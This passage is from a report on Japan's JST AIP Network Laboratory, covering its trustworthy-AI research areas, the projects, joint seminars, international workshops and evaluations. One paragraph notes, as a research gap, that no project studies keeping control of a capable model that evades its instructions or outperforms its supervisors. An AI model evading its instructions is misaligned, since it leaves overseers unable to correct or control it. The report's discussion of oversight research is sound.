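Trust was harder to define. At a meeting in 2024, teams talked past one another because some discussed only the performance of their AI, while others were thinking of the people who use it. Aizawa then adopted a distinction from JST's think tank, the Center for Research and Development Strategy (CRDS), between trustworthiness, which is a quality of the AI for which there is evidence, and trust, which is a person's judgement and may rest on no evidence. A person can therefore trust a bad system or reject a good one.

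The evaluators credited Aizawa with pressing this point, but warned that some researchers still assumed that better AI would automatically be trusted. They also wanted the area to tell the public what it meant by trust, what conditions its methods depended on and how far its guarantees went. Aizawa accepts the distinction between performance and trust, but argues that researchers cannot treat the two separately, because in systems such as public infrastructure, performance may be the main thing that decides whether people trust the AI.

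Seiji Yamada's team at NII models how people come to trust an AI too much or too little, and designs cues that prompt them to reconsider. The team has nearly finished a prototype in which a doctor and an AI read chest X-rays together. In PRESTO, Satoshi Nishida studied the same problem through neuroscience. He scanned the brains of about 60 people as they judged the appeal of AI-generated images, and linked their bias against such images to particular brain responses.

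### Which risks the projects address

The table groups projects by the main risks they address. It covers the first 20 PRESTO projects, Waga's and Tomioka's from 2022, and the CREST teams.

| Risk | PRESTO | CREST |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Hara, Waga | Inui, Sugiyama (symbolic reasoning), Shimizu (causal analysis) |
| Bias | Sasaki (network data), Waga | Kashima, Shimizu |
| Failures and changing conditions | Kobayashi, Nishino, Tomioka | Takamaeda, Mori (surgical robots) |
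| Privacy | None by title | Takamaeda, Kashima |
| False information | None by title | Echizen, Inui |
| Misplaced trust | Nishida | Yamada |

CREST teams thus did most of the work on privacy and false information, although the PRESTO call included both topics. Shinya Takamaeda's team at the University of Tokyo develops federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Isao Echizen's team at NII creates convincing fake video, audio and text to learn how to detect them and make them harmless. Companies have licensed its program for spotting fake faces. Inui's team found a limit to such technical remedies in online experiments, where more people than expected avoided articles that corrected false claims they believed.

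Ichiro Takeuchi's team at Nagoya University works on a statistical error that can mislead scientists who use AI to find patterns in data. If a researcher tests a pattern on the same data the AI found it in, an ordinary statistical test will overstate its significance, because the AI chose the pattern for standing out. The team corrects for that choice and has extended its method to deep learning, including the models behind modern image recognition.

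Judging by their titles and summaries, none of these projects studies how people could keep control of a highly capable general-purpose model, such as one that evades its instructions or outperforms the people who supervise it. Inui's comparison of prompted and internal reasoning comes closest, and Nishino's verifiers might help. The gap follows from the objective, which MEXT wrote around the known weaknesses of deep learning. Arimura's slides show "general-purpose AI" as a separate direction from machine-learning algorithms and "AI systems", and the examples in the call belong to the latter two. By February 2026, CRDS was covering the subject. Its overview of ways to counter AI risks, *AIリスク対策技術* (2026), includes AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people find hard to check) among its keywords.

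### The PRESTO areas opened in 2024 and 2025

JST's newer PRESTO areas on AI focus more on its uses. The area opened in 2024 concerns AI and robots that change how research is done, and its supervisor is the same Ichiro Takeuchi. Aizawa lists it among JST's other programmes without placing it in the AIP Project.

In 2025 JST opened an area on living and working with AI, the nearest successor to Arimura's. *Symbiotic AI Fundamentals* describes nine of its projects. Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University is measuring social biases in language models for medicine, and Hiroki Nishikawa of the University of Osaka wants to calculate how much responsibility human drivers and automated vehicles each bear for an accident. Other projects are developing AI companions to relieve isolation, which one researcher is testing on aged mice, and AI agents that help communities form in virtual worlds. JST's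 project list does not mention the AIP Project. CREST has a similar area on human-AI coexistence. One of its teams runs until March 2031, according to Bekki in *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction*, and two of that team's members, Yohei Oseki and Hitomi Yanaka, held PRESTO grants under Arimura.

JST states that it operates the other 2025 area, *Fundamental Innovation for Real-World Intelligent Systems*, as part of the AIP Project. Its supervisor is Tatsuya Harada of the University of Tokyo, and four of its ten advisers also advised Arimura. The area's priorities are AI that adapts to unpredictable surroundings, the combination of intelligence with robot bodies, and the computing systems to support both. JST wants machines that perform many physical tasks at least as well as people. Fiscal 2025 was the last year of the AIP Project's original plan, so grants of the usual PRESTO length will run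 more than two years past the end of that plan.

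## Meetings and grants that linked the areas, and how they were judged

PRESTO and CREST areas already held their own meetings when JST grouped them in the AIP Network Laboratory. Tokuda's PRESTO area on the internet of things held 11 meetings between December 2019 and November 2024, according to JST. Nearly all lasted two days, and three were also public symposia. The laboratory was meant to extend such contacts across areas. Setsuo Arikawa, its first director, told JST's magazine in 2017 that linking areas that had always run independently was new.

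The laboratory followed four policies meant to stimulate research and win international attention for Japanese work. One was to "develop and educate young researchers", according to *Development of Young Researchers*, JST's page about its grants for them. Arikawa stressed this policy, pointing out that Einstein was 26 when he published special relativity.

Arikawa put the number of researchers in the network at about 1,800. Most of them probably worked in CREST teams, since one team can have several dozen members. PRESTO's share is clearer in JST's later directory, which covers a narrower group. Of the 591 researchers profiled there, 143 (about a quarter) belonged to seven PRESTO areas.

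Katsumi Emura, the chief technology officer of the electronics company NEC, became director in June 2018 and still held the post in July 2022.

### Which grants PRESTO researchers could use

Arikawa thought young people in large teams learned to cooperate but concentrated too much on what their supervisors told them to do. The AIP Challenge was meant to correct this. Young members of CREST teams proposed their own topics that would also serve the team's research, and JST funded the best proposals. PRESTO researchers could not apply, but they needed it less because a PRESTO grant already pays for the holder's own idea. Members of Aizawa's CREST area on trustworthy AI won 47 of these grants between 2021 and 2024, more than any other area.

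In 2018 the laboratory also drew on PRISM, a Cabinet Office fund for expanding public and private research investment. JST's *AIPの課題一覧（グラントNo）*, a list of the laboratory's own grants, includes 24 PRISM awards meant for people who had taken part in the AIP Challenge the year before. One went to Hitomi Yanaka for work on entailment, or whether one sentence follows from another. The scheme was closed to PRESTO researchers, but it could support people who later joined PRESTO, as Yanaka did with a grant under Arimura. Five other PRISM awards, all concerning health or drug discovery, built on particular results from the network.

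AIP Acceleration Research, which JST began in April 2019, was more useful to people who already had PRESTO grants. It funds new projects that build on excellent results from within the laboratory, according to JST's *AIP Accelerated Program*. JST lists 32 projects up to 2025, with four to seven a year. At least seven of their leaders had held PRESTO grants under Kurohashi or Tokuda. Yasuko Matsubara won an Acceleration Research grant in 2021 to turn her real-time forecasts into automatic decisions about operations. Takuya Azumi, who had held grants in two PRESTO areas, won an Acceleration Research grant in 2025 for tools to develop safer automated driving.

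Two of these projects brought PRESTO researchers together. Yusuke Matsui works on finding the closest match to an item in a very large collection. He teamed up with Daichi Amagata and Hiroaki Shiokawa, who design fast algorithms for grouping and searching data, to build a high-speed platform for data science. Takanori Isobe had developed encryption for small devices with a tenth of the delay of the standard AES cipher. He joined Kiichi Niitsu, who builds sensors that generate their own power, to work on security that uses very little electricity.

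These are sensible combinations, but all five researchers came from Tokuda's area and could have met at its meetings. The contacts may well have come from PRESTO rather than from the laboratory, which funded the next step.

The joint call with Germany and France was a separate competition. JST announced it in July 2019 with the two countries' research funders, the DFG and the ANR. The pandemic delayed the selection, and in October 2020 JST announced nine projects. Their topics included cognitive training for older people, robots that interact with humans, and a way to make AI comply with rules in real time. Because the call was for new international projects, holding a PRESTO grant did not automatically qualify a researcher for it.

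Aizawa's CREST area tried something similar on a smaller scale. Its 2021 and 2022 calls were also open to joint Japanese-French proposals, but none of the eight submitted was selected.

The laboratory also supported whole areas by helping to pay for workshops and international symposia that several areas organised together. PRESTO areas could take part on the same terms as CREST areas. In April 2022 the laboratory opened the online directory, the AIP Network Co-Lab, where visitors can search for researchers by technology or application. JST does not broker partnerships through the site beyond its normal support services.

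### Twelve seminars on trustworthy AI

The best evidence of how much PRESTO researchers used the network's meetings comes from the two trustworthy AI areas. Aizawa planned from the start to strengthen ties with Arimura's PRESTO area through joint seminars. Her CREST teams took turns presenting the background to their research in closed sessions that Arimura's researchers could also attend. The subjects ranged from the ethics of online information to the neuroscience of music.

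JST counted 431 attendances across all 12 seminars, held between March 2021 and April 2024. PRESTO members accounted for 33 of these, or about 8 per cent. No PRESTO members attended the seminar on robots that assist human movement or one on the tests an AI diagnostic method should pass, though the latter drew 52 people.

The 8 per cent figure understates PRESTO members' interest because their area was much smaller. In October 2023 JST's directory listed 30 researchers for Arimura's area and 47 for Aizawa's, and the CREST teams also had other staff and students who could attend. It is fairer to compare PRESTO attendance with the number of PRESTO researchers who could have come.

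| Seminars | Researchers in the PRESTO area | PRESTO attendances | Share of possible PRESTO attendances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, March to July 2021 | 11 | 12 | 22% |
| Four, February to May 2022 | 20 | 12 | 15% |
| Two, February and March 2023 | 30 | 4 | 7% |
| One, April 2024 | 19 to 30 | 5 | 17 to 26% |

The range in the last row allows for the PRESTO grants awarded in 2020, most of which had probably ended by April 2024. On this measure, between one in fifteen and one in four PRESTO researchers attended a typical seminar. Turnout was highest at the first two seminars, on citizens' part in public decisions and on online ethics, which each drew four of the 11 PRESTO researchers. Hisashi Kashima's talk on combining human and machine work drew seven of 20, almost the same share. These are reasonable figures for optional lectures on other people's projects, although attendance did not grow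 as fast as the PRESTO area.

The figures cannot show whether the same few people kept coming or whether any of them started working with a CREST team. They also leave out other joint events, such as a special session on AI governance and quality guidelines that PRESTO researchers could attend. Toshikazu Fukushima of CRDS, JST's think tank, also proposed a short series on earlier research into trust, intended for both trustworthy AI areas and a third JST programme, on trust in digital society.

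### Workshops with American and European researchers

The laboratory held its first international meeting, a symposium with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in November 2016. By the third symposium, in March 2019, the French data science institute DATAIA had joined as a partner. A fourth followed in December 2019.

The European Research Consortium for Informatics and Mathematics (ERCIM) was the regular partner from February 2021 and had held five workshops with JST by October 2024. The first was online. For the other four, the table lists the participating areas by supervisor.

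| Workshop | Place | PRESTO areas | CREST areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Online | Tokuda | Aizawa |
| October 2022 | Rocquencourt, France | Tokuda, Higashino | Aizawa |
| October 2023 | Kyoto | Tokuda, Higashino, Arimura and an area on social transformation | Aizawa, Mase, Okabe |
| October 2024 | Budapest | Tokuda, Higashino, Arimura | Aizawa, Okabe |

PRESTO was well represented at the workshops. Tokuda encouraged his researchers to help run them as practice in leadership. Kei Hiroi and Yorie Nakahira served on programme committees, and Yuichi Tanaka and Akira Uchiyama organised discussion groups in Kyoto and Budapest. Arimura's area joined only in 2023. The Kyoto meeting drew the widest range of areas, probably partly because it was in Japan, and holders of AIP Acceleration grants also attended.

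The workshops were meant to share results and build contacts that might lead to joint research, but it is hard to tell how often they led to any. Several of Tokuda's researchers won grants for international work, but the timing does not always suggest that the workshops led to them. Tanaka won one in 2022 for an energy-saving internet of things, a year before he organised his group in Kyoto.

Tokuda's area also built foreign links without the laboratory. It held three workshops with the University of Oulu in Finland, which leads a large project on sixth-generation mobile networks. The partnership led to co-written white papers and articles on future technology, but not to a joint funding application. The area also took groups of eight to ten people to visit laboratories in the United States and Europe.

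A workshop near Paris in July 2022 was more unusual because it brought computer scientists and brain researchers together with social scientists and humanities scholars. Fourteen participants from Japan, including Emura, Aizawa, Mase and Etoh, met 18 Europeans for three days. They split into groups on AI and the brain, AI and trust, and a society in which AI connects physical and digital systems. In an online seminar that autumn, some participants discussed how hard it had been to work across disciplines and cultures.

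In June 2023, Aizawa's area began looking for a way to renew ties with the NSF, and in 2024 two of its researchers attended an event at Carnegie Mellon University for the NSF's AI institutes. The area concluded that it would struggle to find a suitable partner at the NSF and turned its attention to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that was considering cooperation with JST on AI.

The NSF returned as a partner in 2025, but in another field, when it and JST opened a joint call for research on wireless networks, including their security and machine learning distributed across mobile devices. JST planned to give each Japanese team about 110 million yen over three years. The NSF would lead the selection and give each American team about 750,000 dollars. The subject is much closer to Tokuda's PRESTO area than to Aizawa's.

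### Links with RIKEN and between areas

At the launch, JST (2016) planned to coordinate research topics with RIKEN AIP, in addition to the exchanges it had promised. There is little sign that either became routine. Neither Aizawa nor Tokuda describes any joint activity with RIKEN AIP when discussing their areas' outside links.

Some researchers moved between the two halves of the AIP Project. Hiromi Arai, who had worked on privacy in Kurohashi's PRESTO area, was at RIKEN AIP by 2024. At that year's annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, she helped Kashima's CREST team organise a session on AI systems that keep people involved. Her work linked PRESTO, CREST and RIKEN, but those links could have come about through an ordinary academic career.

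Senior researchers are the most visible links between the areas. Higashino advised Tokuda's PRESTO area and supervised one of his own. Kashima and Masataka Goto, who both lead teams under Aizawa, advise an ACT-X area for younger researchers. Mase and Tokuda worked together on a conference session in 2021, and Kurohashi gave the keynote at the last symposium of Tokuda's area. These overlaps help areas share ideas and advice. They arise partly because the field is small enough that JST often needs the same experts for several programmes.

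Joint research is easier to find within an area than between areas. Besides the two acceleration projects, Yuta Sugiura and Hiroki Watanabe of Tokuda's area shared a best paper award at a leading conference on user interfaces in 2024. Shinichi Shirakawa and Takayuki Nishio of the same area combined their work on detecting cyberattacks and on splitting AI calculations between devices. PRESTO already encouraged this kind of cooperation before the AIP Project.

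Aizawa wrote that the network had strengthened exchange between researchers in CREST, PRESTO and ACT-X, especially younger ones, and had made possible events that would have been hard for one area to organise alone. But she warned that a growing number of problems in AI were too broad for a single area. She wanted future strategic objectives to come with stronger measures for cooperation between areas, which suggests that the laboratory had not yet provided enough.

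### Who judged the network

JST evaluates each area separately, so it credits the network's activities to the area concerned. In the mid-term evaluation of Aizawa's area, the panel praised the area's part in the ERCIM workshops and the meeting near Paris as a major contribution to international networks. It also counted the 47 AIP Challenge grants in the area's favour. The panel partly blamed the pandemic for the weak cooperation between the area's own teams. For outside links, it advised the area to look beyond the network to large American technology companies and JST's programmes on technology and society.

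The evaluations of Kurohashi's and Yasuura's PRESTO areas gave the network less attention, and neither mentioned the AIP Project. But a panel that evaluates only one area cannot judge whether the laboratory as a whole achieved more than the areas would have by themselves. That would require comparing the areas, for example by counting joint papers between them before and after 2016.

The government's mid-term reviews did not fill this gap, because MEXT's information committee in 2020 and CSTI in 2022 reviewed only RIKEN AIP. This was probably because the project's two parts were funded separately and JST already had its own system for evaluating areas. The division makes administrative sense, but it left out JST's part, which had the larger budget. CSTI relied on JST's network to explain how the project covered fields other than AI, but did not assess the results.

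A final evaluation of the AIP Project was due in 2026. If it has the same scope as the two mid-term reviews, it will not cover the network either.

### Beyond March 2026

JST made commitments under the network's name that run past the project's planned end in March 2026. Funding for the wireless research with the NSF was to run from April 2026 to March 2029. In its June 2025 guide for applicants to that call, JST still described the AIP Project as under way and the laboratory as the part that links research areas.

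JST was also still adding areas. *2025 年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（CREST・さきがけ・ACT-X）募集要項* (2025), JST's guide to that year's calls, lists a new CREST area with the AIP label, led by Tetsuya Ogata and on the same subject as Harada's new PRESTO area. If the CREST grants run for the usual length, Ogata's first teams could work until about 2031. JST also awarded seven AIP Acceleration grants in 2025, the most in any year.

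None of this proves that MEXT extended the AIP Project. A funder can keep paying grants for years after the programme behind them has closed, and the laboratory never had a building or research staff to disband. JST can also arrange international work directly through CREST. In January 2026 it announced a joint call with France's ANR for two CREST areas, one of them on people and AI living and working together, in *科学技術振興機構（ＪＳＴ）の戦略的創造研究推進事業 2026 年度研究提案募集に関するお知らせ* (2026). The call is not open to PRESTO applicants.
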